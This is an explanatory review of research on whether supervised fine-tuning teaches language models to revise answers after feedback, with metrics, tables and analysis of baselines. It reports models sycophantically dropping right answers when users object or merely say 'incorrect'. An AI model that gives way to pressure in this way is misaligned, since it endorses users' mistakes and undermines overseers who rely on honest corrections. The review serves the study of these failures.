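# Does supervised fine-tuning teach language models to revise their answers in response to feedback?

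## What does it mean to respond well to feedback, and what does supervised fine-tuning train?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gets most of its ability from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further to make it useful, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect examples of the text they want, often problems with correct solutions, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce those texts.

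People often respond to a model's answer by questioning it, disputing it, pasting in an error message or explaining what went wrong, and the model answers again. *Feedback* here means any message about the model's answer that arrives before it answers again, and the *first answer* and *second answer* are the ones before and after that message. Ideally, the model fixes a wrong first answer and keeps a right one. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether SFT can teach this.

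Responding well to feedback matters for safety as well as convenience, because human oversight of AI systems relies largely on people noticing mistakes and telling the system about them. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, points out that this kind of oversight assumes human input improves the output. An overseer can't steer a model that ignores sound objections, and a model that gives way to every objection will also endorse the overseer's mistakes.

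### Counting what changes between two answers

Take a set of questions with known answers and mark both of the model's attempts at each. Every question then falls into one of four transitions: wrong to right (a *correction*), right to wrong (a *harmful change*), right to right, or wrong to wrong. The questions right at the end are the ones that stayed right plus the corrections. The questions right at the start are the ones that stayed right plus the harmful changes. Subtract, and the ones that stayed right cancel:

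$$\text{net gain} = \text{Acc}_2 - \text{Acc}_1 = \text{corrections} - \text{harmful changes}$$

with both terms on the right as shares of all questions. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, give a real case. They told Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash that its solutions to mathematics problems might contain an error and had it try again. It corrected 4.6% of the problems and spoiled 15.8%, so accuracy fell by 11.2 points, from 52.6% to 41.4%.

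Two models can have the same net change in accuracy after feedback even if they respond to it differently. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly at first. If model A then corrects 8 wrong answers and changes 8 right answers to wrong ones, while model B repeats all its first answers, both still score 60.

| | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Right → right | Wrong → wrong | Right at the end |
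|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 8 | 52 | 32 | 60 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

Both have a net gain of zero, and nobody would want to treat them as the same model. It helps to divide by the number of questions where each change was possible. Model A fixed 8 of its 40 wrong answers (20%) and lost 8 of its 60 right ones (13%). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, build their measurements on rates of this kind. Their "confidence level" (CL) is the share of right first answers that stay right, their "critique score" (CS) is the share of wrong ones that become right, and the two fix the final accuracy:

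$$\text{Acc}_2 = \text{Acc}_1 \times \text{CL} + (1 - \text{Acc}_1) \times \text{CS}$$

For model A that is 0.6 × 0.867 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.60.

Even if model A's two rates stay fixed, its net gain depends on how hard the questions are. On a hard set, where it gets 20 of 100 right at first, it corrects 16 and spoils about 3, a gain of 13. On an easy set, where it starts with 90 right, it corrects 2 and spoils 12, a loss of 10. This complicates comparing a model before and after SFT, because SFT on correct solutions is meant to raise first-answer accuracy. If it succeeds, fewer errors remain to fix and more right answers are at risk. The conditional rates remove this arithmetic effect, but comparing them is still imperfect because the errors that survive training are probably the harder ones.

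Yang and colleagues' results show the effect. On grade-school word problems, GPT-4 Turbo kept 96.8% of its right answers and Llama3-8B-Instruct, a much weaker model, kept 91.7%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while the Llama model's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. The Llama model fixed a larger share of its errors, but it also had far more errors to fix.

The four transitions and the accuracy figures both count a repeated wrong answer the same as a new wrong answer. When five models reviewed their own answers to materials science questions in *MatSciBench* (2025), the model repeated its first answer in 56.1% of the cases that stayed wrong and gave a new wrong answer in another 28.1%.

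### Kinds of feedback

What counts as a good response depends on how much information the message carries.

| Feedback | Example | A good response |
|---|---|---|
| A request to check again | "Are you sure?" | Rework the problem, and change the answer only if an error turns up |
| Bare disagreement | "I think it's 12." | The same, with 12 as one more candidate to test |
| A verdict known to be true | "The answer key marks this wrong." | Drop the answer and look for a different one |
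| Test output | "Expected 7, got 8." | Trace the failure to its cause and repair it without breaking what worked |
| A reasoned critique | "You counted the corner squares twice." | Check the argument, then accept as much of it as holds up |
| Evidence | A passage from a reference work | Weigh how reliable and relevant it is, and update to match |

In ordinary conversation, people ask "Are you sure?" after wrong answers more often than after right ones, so the question is a weak hint that the answer is wrong. But if an experiment asks it after every answer, it carries no information about which answers are wrong. Jittham asked it of six models, all now superseded, that had just judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and they reversed 4–11% of their judgments. When the user flatly contradicted them instead, they reversed 15–34%.

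Changing an answer to agree with the user, when the user has given no good reason, is *sycophancy*. A model can avoid it by never changing any answer, so it makes sense to also measure whether the model corrects its mistakes when given evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests both with two follow-ups. One names a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, and the other supplies a reference note. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its right answers under pressure and used the note to fix 60.7% of its wrong ones. Qwen3-8B abandoned only 17.1% and fixed 53.7%, so a model can yield to pressure far less often and still make nearly as much use of evidence.

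If a model is told "that's wrong" only after wrong answers, it has no chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so the experiment doesn't penalize a model that changes its answer every time. The message also doesn't show where the mistake is. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models up to five attempts at tasks that require specialist knowledge and measured what share of the requirements they missed at first were met later. Models told only that they had failed repaired 34.4%, about the same as the 36.5% they managed by starting afresh without feedback. Critiques from a model that could see the grading criteria raised this to 73.8%, although some of that help was information about what the criteria require. In programming, a bare fail verdict helped much more when the model could find the bug unaided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more of the problems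 with it than in independent attempts.

Test output contains more information, but a model still has to act on it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how small models respond after a command to an outside tool fails and the error message appears in the transcript. The models' most likely next output was an exact copy of the failed command in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of this increase came simply from having the command in the transcript, which seems to make copying more likely.

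Evidence also complicates what counts as a good revision. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a revision should be judged by the support available at the time. The four transitions measure only outcomes, so they will sometimes penalise a model for trusting a credible source that is mistaken, or credit it for accepting a baseless guess that happens to be true. This does little harm when an experiment's evidence is reliable, but it matters in tests that attribute false claims to trustworthy sources. In one comparison by Shapira and colleagues, where half the suggested answers were right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a source described as trustworthy. For Claude Sonnet 5 the rates were 78% and 98%. Neither pattern looks ideal, since Opus 5 seldom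 adopted suggestions even from trustworthy sources, while Sonnet 5 adopted most suggestions from either source.

### Why attention turned to training

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking models to revise is enough to improve their answers. They had models answer a question, review their own answer and then answer again, with no outside information. None of the review prompts they tried improved accuracy. GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on grade-school mathematics after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice commonsense questions. The size of the drop depended on the prompt's wording. Llama-2 lost 18.5 points on the mathematics problems with one review prompt and 4 with another.

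Huang and colleagues traced some of the improvements reported in earlier papers to the use of true labels. Those experiments stopped revision as soon as an answer was correct, so a correct answer could never be replaced with a wrong one. With the labels, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the mathematics set. Without them, the models could not reliably tell whether their own reasoning was right, so they spoiled correct answers. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), similarly found no reliable evidence that prompting alone worked on general tasks, but it did find success with trustworthy outside feedback and with large-scale fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues cite both papers to describe the problem their training method is meant to solve.

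The 2023 title is too sweeping for current models. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 revise its solutions to logic puzzles whose answers are easy to verify. Its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. On a multiple-choice reasoning benchmark, the same model corrected its answers to 12.75% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%. Prompting alone now often works where a model can easily check its answer, and the case for training is strongest where it can't.

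### What the loss covers

SFT works by minimising a *loss*, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts the example texts. Write $x$ for the input, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the target text, and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. For one example the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, given the input and the target tokens so far. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training nudges $\theta$ to bring the total down over many examples. The input affects the predictions but adds nothing to the sum. In practice the software applies a mask, as *Aegis* (2025) spells out in its version of the formula, so that only tokens of the response count.

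In *single-turn SFT*, $x$ is a problem and $y$ is a correct solution. Every term in the sum is then the probability of a solution token given the problem and the earlier part of the solution, so no term contains a previous attempt or feedback. Two models that give identical first answers therefore have exactly the same loss, even if one gives in whenever a user objects and the other never changes its answer.

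Single-turn SFT will usually affect revision too, because the same parameters produce both the first answer and the revised one. But the training data doesn't determine whether revision improves or worsens, since any effect has to come through generalisation. Getting better at algebra might help a model find its own mistake, while learning to favour one particular solution more strongly might make it repeat the mistake.

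In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that standard SFT trains models to imitate good answers without assigning credit for how an answer should change after criticism. This seems right for single-turn SFT, but the input $x$ can also include feedback. Yang and colleagues put the question and a first answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, into the input and train on the final answer. Other researchers also include a critique, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models may then learn to follow critiques whether or not they are good.

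Ordinary chat training data can also contain feedback by accident. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the Mellum 2 model for which the loss was computed on every assistant turn. If a user in a training conversation complains and gets a corrected answer, this method trains the model to produce the correction, but also the original mistake unless that mistake is masked from the loss.

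The main alternative to SFT is *reinforcement learning* (RL). The model writes its own answers $y$, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This raises the expected reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x, y)]$. Text that the current model produces is called *on-policy data*. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that training on text from other sources may never address the errors that arise only when the model continues from its own words.

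On-policy data and RL are often used together, but they are separate choices. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) keeps the SFT loss but samples training text from the current model throughout training. RL that rewards only first answers trains second answers no more directly than single-turn SFT does. When an RL method beats an SFT baseline at revision, the cause could be the reward, the source of the text, or the fact that only the RL method trained on second answers.

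## How do studies of self-correction build their supervised baselines?

Papers on self-correction often compare a new training method with "SFT", but the term covers quite different kinds of training. Some papers train the model to reply to complaints about wrong answers, while others train it only on problems and solutions. We can infer little about one kind from the failure of another, so it helps to check what the training examples contain.

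Suppose the problem is to find the price of an €80 jacket after a shop takes 25% off, then a further 10% off the reduced price. The right answer is €54, since the first discount brings the price to €60 and the second takes off another €6. An easy mistake is to add the discounts and take 35% off, which gives €52. The common baselines would turn this problem into the following training examples.

| Baseline | Input | Text that training makes more likely | Who wrote that text |
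|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn SFT | The problem | "25% off €80 is €60. 10% off €60 is €54." | A person or another model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The problem | A similar solution that ends in €54 | The model itself |
| Two-turn STaR | The problem, the model's €52 answer, "Incorrect, try again" | "I added the discounts, but the second applies to €60. So €54." | The model itself, replying to its mistake |
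| Pair-SFT | The problem, the model's €52 answer, a request to revise | "25% off €80 is €60. 10% off €60 is €54." | The model itself, in a separate attempt |
| Written corrections | The problem, a €52 answer, sometimes a critique | "The discounts don't add up to 35%. The price is €54." | A person or a stronger model |
| Teacher dialogues | The problem, the model's €52 answer, "What price does the 10% apply to?" | The model's replies in a conversation that reaches €54 | The model itself, with a teacher's help |

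### What the examples teach

Single-turn SFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning both train on examples that contain no feedback, but they differ in where the solutions come from. In rejection sampling, the model attempts each problem several times, a checker throws out the attempts that reach a wrong answer, and training makes the remaining attempts more likely. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is an early version that repeats the cycle with the improved model.

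The original STaR had only one turn, but studies of self-correction use the name for a two-turn version. Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe theirs in detail in *DRIFT*. If the model's first answer is wrong, it receives a fixed complaint and tries again. They keep only the cases where the second answer is right, and train the model on that answer with the whole preceding exchange as input.

Pair-SFT builds each training example from a wrong attempt and a right attempt that the model made independently, with a request to revise placed between them. Welleck, Lu and colleagues introduced the idea in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct* (2022), where they trained a separate "corrector" model on pairs of worse and better outputs for the same input. Kumar and colleagues adapted it so that one model gives both answers. Because the right attempt was made independently, it doesn't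 mention the mistake. In the jacket example, single-turn SFT could use the same target word for word, and a model could learn to produce it while ignoring the €52 answer. In two-turn STaR, the model does write the target in response to the request to revise, though it may also have started over to do so.

The two methods also yield very different amounts of data. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 of 16 attempts. Pair-SFT can match any of the 6 wrong attempts with any of the 10 right ones, which gives 60 possible examples. For two-turn STaR, the model has to reply to each wrong attempt, and if it fixes one in six, this yields one example. But the 60 pairs reuse the same 16 texts, so they have less variety than 60 independent examples would. Kumar and colleagues used both methods as baselines and got at most a small net gain from either.

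Training on written corrections is an older approach and costs more. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had people write summaries, critiques of summaries and improved summaries, and trained a model on all three. In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues report that the critique data had about 100,000 examples. Later projects had ChatGPT write the feedback instead, but one still used 178,000 examples and another used 274,000. Kamoi and colleagues note that researchers hadn't explored whether a small amount of data would be enough.

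*Recursive Introspection* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) combines written corrections with the model's own mistakes. Its method, RISE, has the current model attempt each problem several times and tells it after each attempt that the response is incorrect. RISE then replaces the next attempt with a better one, either from a stronger model or the best of several samples from the model itself. Training gives more weight to replacements with higher rewards relative to the average for that problem. The cycle repeats with the updated model, so the mistakes in the data stay close to the ones the model now makes.

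Using only their own samples, Llama 3 8B improved by 8.2% on grade-school mathematics and Mistral 7B by 6.6%. With further variants of the method, Llama 2 7B gained 17.7% over five turns and Mistral 7B 23.9%, while GPT-3.5 without the training gained 4.6%. Better revision may not account for all of these gains, because most of the tests took a majority vote over the answers from all turns so far, and voting can raise accuracy even when later answers are no better than the first. For Llama 2, at least, five turns of revision did better than five independent first attempts.

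In teacher dialogues, a teacher who knows the answer gives hints over several turns based on the model's mistakes, and the model is trained on the conversations that end with a correct answer. Ignoring a good hint usually makes the model do worse, whereas a fixed "try again" contains no details about the mistake that the model could use.

### Learning from feedback without learning to answer it

Some studies use critiques to improve the training answers but leave the critiques themselves out of the training data. For the supervised stage of *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer harmful requests, criticise its own answers against written principles and rewrite them. They then trained a model to produce the rewritten answer directly from the request. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), Scheurer, Campos and colleagues had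 a model use people's comments to improve its summaries, then trained on the original input paired with the best improved summary.

For the jacket problem, this would mean using the comment about the second discount to get a good solution, then deleting both the comment and the €52 answer. The remaining problem and solution have the same form as a single-turn SFT example, so a model can learn a lot from feedback this way without practicing how to respond to it.

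A study can also include the critique in the training target. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (LeMa, 2023), An, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 find the error in a wrong solution, explain it and correct it. They trained smaller models to write the explanation and the correction, then tested them on ordinary problems, with no wrong solution to revise.

In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps. They call their method critique-augmented agentic fine-tuning (CAFT), and they test it on a customer-service desk for airline and retail customers and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The model being trained, or student, first attempts the tasks. An expert model with access to the reference solutions then reviews every step. When a step is wrong, the training example keeps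 it in the input and adds a message saying that a coach has flagged it. The student is trained to write the expert's critique and then the correct action. At test time, the student has no coach and receives no such message.

Zeng and colleagues trained four students in both environments and varied what they did with the flagged steps. Averaged over the eight combinations, the success rates were:

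| Training | Wrong step in the input? | Target for flagged steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.8% |
| Action distillation | No | Corrected action | 51.2% |
| Correction only | Yes | Corrected action | 52.5% |
| Critique only | Yes | Critique | 57.4% |
| Full CAFT | Yes | Critique, then corrected action | 59.5% |

Training on critiques worked better than training on corrected actions in every combination, by 5.0 points on average. The average falls to 3.1 points without the WebShop result for the small model Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which completed 37.1% of the tasks after training on corrections and 54.8% after training on critiques. Leaving the mistake in the input, by itself, helped Nemotron by 5.5 points in each environment but made almost no difference on average for the three Gemma students.

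When the researchers removed the expert's access to the reference solutions but kept the detailed instructions, success on the customer-service tasks fell by 7.5 points on average. With that access, even a model that served as its own expert improved, from 65.1% to 69.4% on customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop. So the expert doesn't have to be a stronger model for the method to help, but it does seem to need the reference solutions.

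This is good evidence that critiques make useful training material, but it doesn't show whether the agents respond well to criticism, because they receive none in the main tests. Zeng and colleagues ran one experiment with the expert present at test time and found fewer mistakes. For Nemotron on WebShop, corrections per attempt fell from 5.99 to 2.66. But the expert replaced the flagged actions itself, so the agents still didn't have to revise anything.

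The same limit applies to Correction-SFT, a supervised control that Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) used in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization*. The control combines LeMa's teacher-written corrections with input tags that mark solutions as correct or incorrect. They trained small Qwen3.5 models on questions about images, with a 27-billion-parameter teacher. The comparison method was GRPO, a form of RL that scores several of the model's own answers to each question and favours the better ones.

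| Qwen3.5-2B | Image tests | Text tests | Video tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.8% | 45.3% | 60.6% |
| Correction-SFT | 57.6% | 44.1% | 59.3% |
| GRPO | 59.2% | 47.4% | 61.9% |

Correction-SFT helped slightly on the kind of question used in training and hurt elsewhere, and the 0.8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. This suggests that training on a teacher's corrections can damage a small model's other abilities. The result doesn't show whether SFT can teach revision, because all the tests asked for a single answer.

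### How a baseline can be too weak

Suppose a model answers 40% of problems correctly, and a second copy, fine-tuned on good solutions, revises those answers and gets 55% right. The 15-point gain may not come from revision, because the same fine-tuning might have raised the first answers to 55% as well. In that case, the second copy could be solving each problem without using the first answer.

Kamoi and colleagues call a comparison unfair when the model that revises answers gets stronger fine-tuning than the model that writes the first answers, and they give Welleck and colleagues' work as an example. Such an experiment can still show that the final answers are better than those of other methods. To show that revision itself helps, an experiment has to start from the best first answers that the available data and tools allow. Single-turn SFT on the same problems is therefore a useful baseline,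 even though it contains no feedback.

Mu and colleagues include that baseline, along with several others. They trained two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, on competition mathematics. Their five-turn SFT baseline uses conversations in which the model gets up to five attempts and receives the message "Incorrect. Please think again." after each wrong one. The model is trained only on the last answer in each conversation. DRIFT, their proposed method, uses the same conversations but gives them different weights. SCoRe (Kumar and colleagues' method) and UFO are both forms of RL. The scores below are the percentages of questions solved within five attempts, averaged over three mathematics tests and three multiple-choice tests.

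| Training | Qwen, maths | Qwen, multiple choice | Llama, maths | Llama, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 57.9 | 32.3 | 63.8 |
| Single-turn SFT | 43.9 | 59.5 | 36.2 | 63.5 |
| Two-turn STaR | 43.4 | 66.7 | 37.0 | 68.0 |
| Five-turn SFT | 46.7 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 63.8 |
| Two-turn SCoRe (RL) | 46.9 | 67.9 | 38.0 | 67.8 |
| Five-turn UFO (RL) | 48.5 | 71.8 | 39.9 | 72.3 |
| Five-turn DRIFT | 49.5 | 71.5 | 41.2 | 70.1 |

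For Llama, five-turn SFT did not do meaningfully better than single-turn SFT, averaging 50.0% over all six tests compared with 49.9%. For Qwen, five-turn SFT gained 8.5 points over the untrained model, but single-turn SFT gained 5.3. Comparing five-turn SFT with the untrained model alone would have made the correction data look much more useful than it was.

Five-turn SFT also looks weaker than it needed to be. DRIFT gives each conversation the weight

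$$w = \frac{e^{R/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad R = c\,\gamma^{L-1} - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{L}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the last answer is right and 0 if it's wrong, $L$ is the number of attempts, $E$ is the number of different answers among them, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over all the conversations about that problem. With the settings Mu and colleagues used ($\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.5$), a right answer on the first attempt gives $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A right answer on the second attempt, after a different wrong one, gives $e^9$, about 8,100, and five different wrong answers give 1. So if the model ever solves a problem, its failures on that problem have almost no effect on training.

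Five-turn SFT gives every conversation a weight of 1, apparently including those that never reach a right answer. These made up about 26% of the total when the researchers sampled 16 conversations per problem. If they were included, roughly a quarter of this baseline's training targets are wrong answers. Most people would filter these out before fine-tuning, as the two-turn STaR baseline does. The comparison has no five-turn baseline without the failures, so it doesn't show how much of DRIFT's advantage comes from filtering and how much from its more detailed weights.

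The gap between SFT and RL varies considerably with the choice of baseline. Five-turn RL with UFO beat five-turn SFT by 5.3 points for Qwen and 6.1 for Llama, averaged over all six tests. Two-turn RL beat two-turn SFT, whose training data contains only successes, by 2.3 points for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama.

### Choices that look like details

Researchers have to decide whether to train on the mistakes in recorded corrections. Mu and colleagues found that DRIFT was less accurate when it trained on every answer in a conversation than when it trained only on the last. This makes sense, because every earlier answer was wrong. But a conversation ends if the first answer is right, so DRIFT and five-turn SFT also train on correct first answers. Two-turn STaR, as Mu and colleagues built it, trains only on second answers.

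Leaving correct behaviour out of the training data can lower performance. Zeng and colleagues normally give the student's correct steps a tenth of the weight of flagged ones. When they removed the correct steps, Nemotron's success rate on customer service fell from 60.3% to 53.2%. Raising the weight to a half also lowered it, to 54.7%. A baseline trained only on repairs might therefore do badly for reasons that have little to do with whether SFT can teach revision.

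The number of rounds of data collection matters because the model changes as it learns. RL usually samples new answers throughout training, while many SFT baselines collect their data once. Mu and colleagues paused DRIFT halfway, collected new conversations from the partly trained model and used those for the second half. With the same number of training steps, Qwen's average rose from 60.5% to 61.2%. A second round of CAFT helped more on WebShop, by 5.3 points on average, but on customer service it helped two student models and hurt the other two. The WebShop models also got more training in total, so the gain there may not come entirely from fresher data.

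Equal budgets are hard to arrange because two methods can use the same number of questions and samples and still get different amounts of training data. Lee and colleagues gave all their main methods the same 76,800 draws of training questions and the same number of steps. At each step, both GRPO and Correction-SFT sampled eight student answers to each of at least 384 questions. GRPO trained on those answers, while Correction-SFT used them to find the hardest questions, and the teacher wrote corrections for at most 96 of those questions.

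A model that revises generates at least two answers at test time, so Kamoi and colleagues recommend comparing it with other ways to use the extra computation. One is to sample several answers and take a majority vote. Another is to have a separate model or program pick the best of them.

Learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, is another possible source of unfairness. SFT and RL may work best at different rates, so using one rate for everything can handicap a method. Lee and colleagues used $10^{-6}$ throughout, then tested whether a higher rate would have helped their distillation baselines, which train a student to match a teacher's predictions. Rates ten and fifty times higher raised the image scores by at most half a point and lowered the text and video scores. This largely rules out a handicap for distillation, but they didn't run the same test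 on Correction-SFT. On customer service, Zeng and colleagues used $3 \times 10^{-6}$ for CAFT and $10^{-5}$ for imitating the expert's complete attempts, which makes it harder to attribute the differences in those results to the training data alone.

### Whether the test gives away the verdict

In Mu and colleagues' tests, as in their training, a checker stops the conversation as soon as the model gives a right answer. Their score counts a question as solved if any of the first $k$ answers is right:

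$$\text{multi@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{t \le k} V(y_{i,t})$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions and $V(y_{i,t})$ is 1 if the answer to question $i$ on attempt $t$ is right and 0 otherwise. This score can't fall as the model gets more attempts. Harmful changes can't occur because the complaint only follows a wrong answer.

On GPQA-diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the score mostly measures whether the model tries a different option. Someone who picks at random five times, repeats allowed, will hit the right option with probability $1 - 0.75^5$, or about 76%. The best score in the comparison was lower, at 72.7%, for Qwen trained with DRIFT. Someone who never picked the same option twice would score 100%.

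Mu and colleagues noticed part of this. They describe a UFO-trained model that repeated the same reasoning as it worked through the options, and they suggest that training against repetition lets models guess by elimination. The effect on the comparison is large. For Qwen, more than four fifths of UFO's lead over five-turn SFT comes from the three multiple-choice tests. On the mathematics tests, where guessing helps much less, UFO leads by 1.8 points.

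Qu and colleagues ran RISE in two ways. In one, a checker ends the conversation once the model's answer is correct. In the other, which they used for most of their tests, the model has to keep revising even after a correct answer, so it can also change a correct answer to a wrong one.

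## Does training on correct solutions alone change how a model takes criticism?

Single-turn SFT computes its loss only on first answers, so the only way to learn how the trained model responds to criticism is to challenge its answers and count how often it changes them. Two groups did this in 2026, one with general science questions and the other with chemical reactions.

### Science questions and three kinds of message

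Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on single-turn science questions. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions, answers and explanations from passages of scientific papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro removed the ambiguous or unsupported ones. The researchers then tested the models on ChemBench (chemistry), TRQA (biomedicine) and EarthSE (earth science). After each first answer, they sent the model a message that challenged the answer, endorsed it or asked the model to check it. One request for a check was "Can you verify your reasoning? I want to make sure nothing was overlooked." The messages contained no scientific information, and their tone was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

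After SFT, both models were more accurate following the message, mostly because their first answers had improved. The 4B model's average accuracy after the message rose from 38.15% to 39.09%, but its first-answer accuracy rose nearly as much, from 39.2% to 40.1%, so its net gain from revision barely changed (from −1.1 points to −1.0). The 9B model's accuracy after the message rose from 45.4% to 47.1%, and its net gain from revision rose from 0.1 points to 0.7.

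The separate counts of corrections and harmful changes look more worrying at first. On TRQA, the 4B model's corrections rose from 0 to 1.16% of questions, and its harmful changes from 1.16% to 2.91%. These percentages stand for very few questions, though. Xu and colleagues used 200 questions from ChemBench, and the sizes of the other two tests can be inferred from the published figures, which fit 172 questions for TRQA and 250 for EarthSE. If that inference is right, TRQA harmful changes went from two questions to five. Adding up all three tests gives these counts out of 622:

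| | First answers right | Corrections | Harmful changes | Second answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before SFT | 248 | 2 | 9 | 241 |
| 4B after SFT | 254 | 7 | 13 | 248 |
| 9B before SFT | 285 | 18 | 17 | 286 |
| 9B after SFT | 294 | 17 | 13 | 298 |

After SFT, the 4B model made more corrections and more harmful changes, but the increase in harmful changes was only four questions. With another sample of questions, a count of 9 could easily come out as 6 or 12. In the 9B model, by contrast, corrections stayed about level and harmful changes fell.

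Neither model often switched between right and wrong answers. Even after SFT, the 4B model did so on only 20 of the 622 questions. These totals combine all three kinds of message, so the challenges alone could have had a larger effect. The training was also light, with one pass through the data at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and it raised first-answer accuracy by only about a point. Heavier SFT might have changed more.

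### Why corrections and harmful changes can rise together

Xu and colleagues also trained several variants with SFT and compared their corrections with their harmful changes. Variants with stronger SFT made more of both, and the one with the strongest SFT made more harmful changes than corrections. Xu and colleagues attribute this to SFT not rewarding justified changes, so that a model can learn to change its answers more without learning when it should.

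A simple calculation shows what such a plot can tell us. Suppose a model pays no attention to the message and just answers a share $r$ of the questions again from scratch. If it gets a particular question right with probability $p$, the chance of a wrong answer followed by a right one is $(1-p)p$. The chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is $p(1-p)$, which is the same. Averaged over all the questions,

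$$\text{corrections} = \text{harmful changes} = r \, \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$$

A model that starts over more often will make more corrections and more harmful changes, in equal numbers, even if it has become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To make more corrections than harmful changes, it has to change its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, or reason better on the second attempt than on the first.

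The plot therefore supports part of Xu and colleagues' reading. The SFT variants showed little sign of changing wrong answers more readily than right ones, and the strongest did worse than blind re-answering would. SFT gives no credit for justified changes, which explains why nothing in the training separates corrections from new errors. The RL method that Xu and colleagues propose rewards corrections and penalises new errors, and it did separate them. But the lack of credit doesn't explain why SFT should make a model change its answers more often. In the main results, the 9B model switched between right and wrong slightly less often after SFT, on 30 questions compared with 35.

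### A chemistry model that abandons right answers

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, found a much larger problem. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict the main product of a chemical reaction from the starting molecules, using 40,000 reactions from US patents. An answer counted as right only if it matched the recorded product exactly. The model, which they call Resonance, went through three stages of training:

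1. SFT on solutions by a stronger model, Kimi K3, which could see the recorded product while it wrote them.
2. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the model's own solutions. Out of eight attempts at each reaction, the researchers kept the correct ones below a length limit, for a total of 47,492.
3. Preference training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes a right and a wrong attempt at the same reaction and makes the right one more likely relative to the wrong one.

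None of this data contains feedback. After each stage, the researchers gave the model 5,000 new reactions and sent a second message after its first answer, whether or not that answer was right. One version of the message began "Your answer above is incorrect." For comparison, a neutral version asked the model to review its work and either keep or change its answer. The researchers also had the model attempt each reaction again without seeing its earlier answer or any feedback.

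| | After SFT on teacher solutions | After rejection sampling | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 31.0% | 38.9% | 42.8% |
| Accuracy lost when told "incorrect", compared with neutral review | 3.7 points | 4.1 points | 9.2 points |
| Right answers lost: told "incorrect" | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% |
| Right answers lost: neutral review | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
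| Right answers lost: fresh attempt | 41.8% | 28.0% | 25.1% |
| Wrong answers fixed: told "incorrect" | 6.3% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Wrong answers fixed: neutral review | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| Wrong answers fixed: fresh attempt | 17.2% | 17.7% | 17.4% |

Accuracy rose at every stage, but so did the number of points the model lost after being told "incorrect". The stages had different effects, so training on correct solutions doesn't explain the whole trend. Rejection sampling made the model less likely to abandon a right answer, with the rate falling from 31.0% to 21.5%. The loss in points still grew slightly because the model had more right answers to lose. If it had kept its earlier rates, the loss would have been about 6.8 points instead of 4.1. The large increase in the loss came with preference training, which is a different method from SFT.

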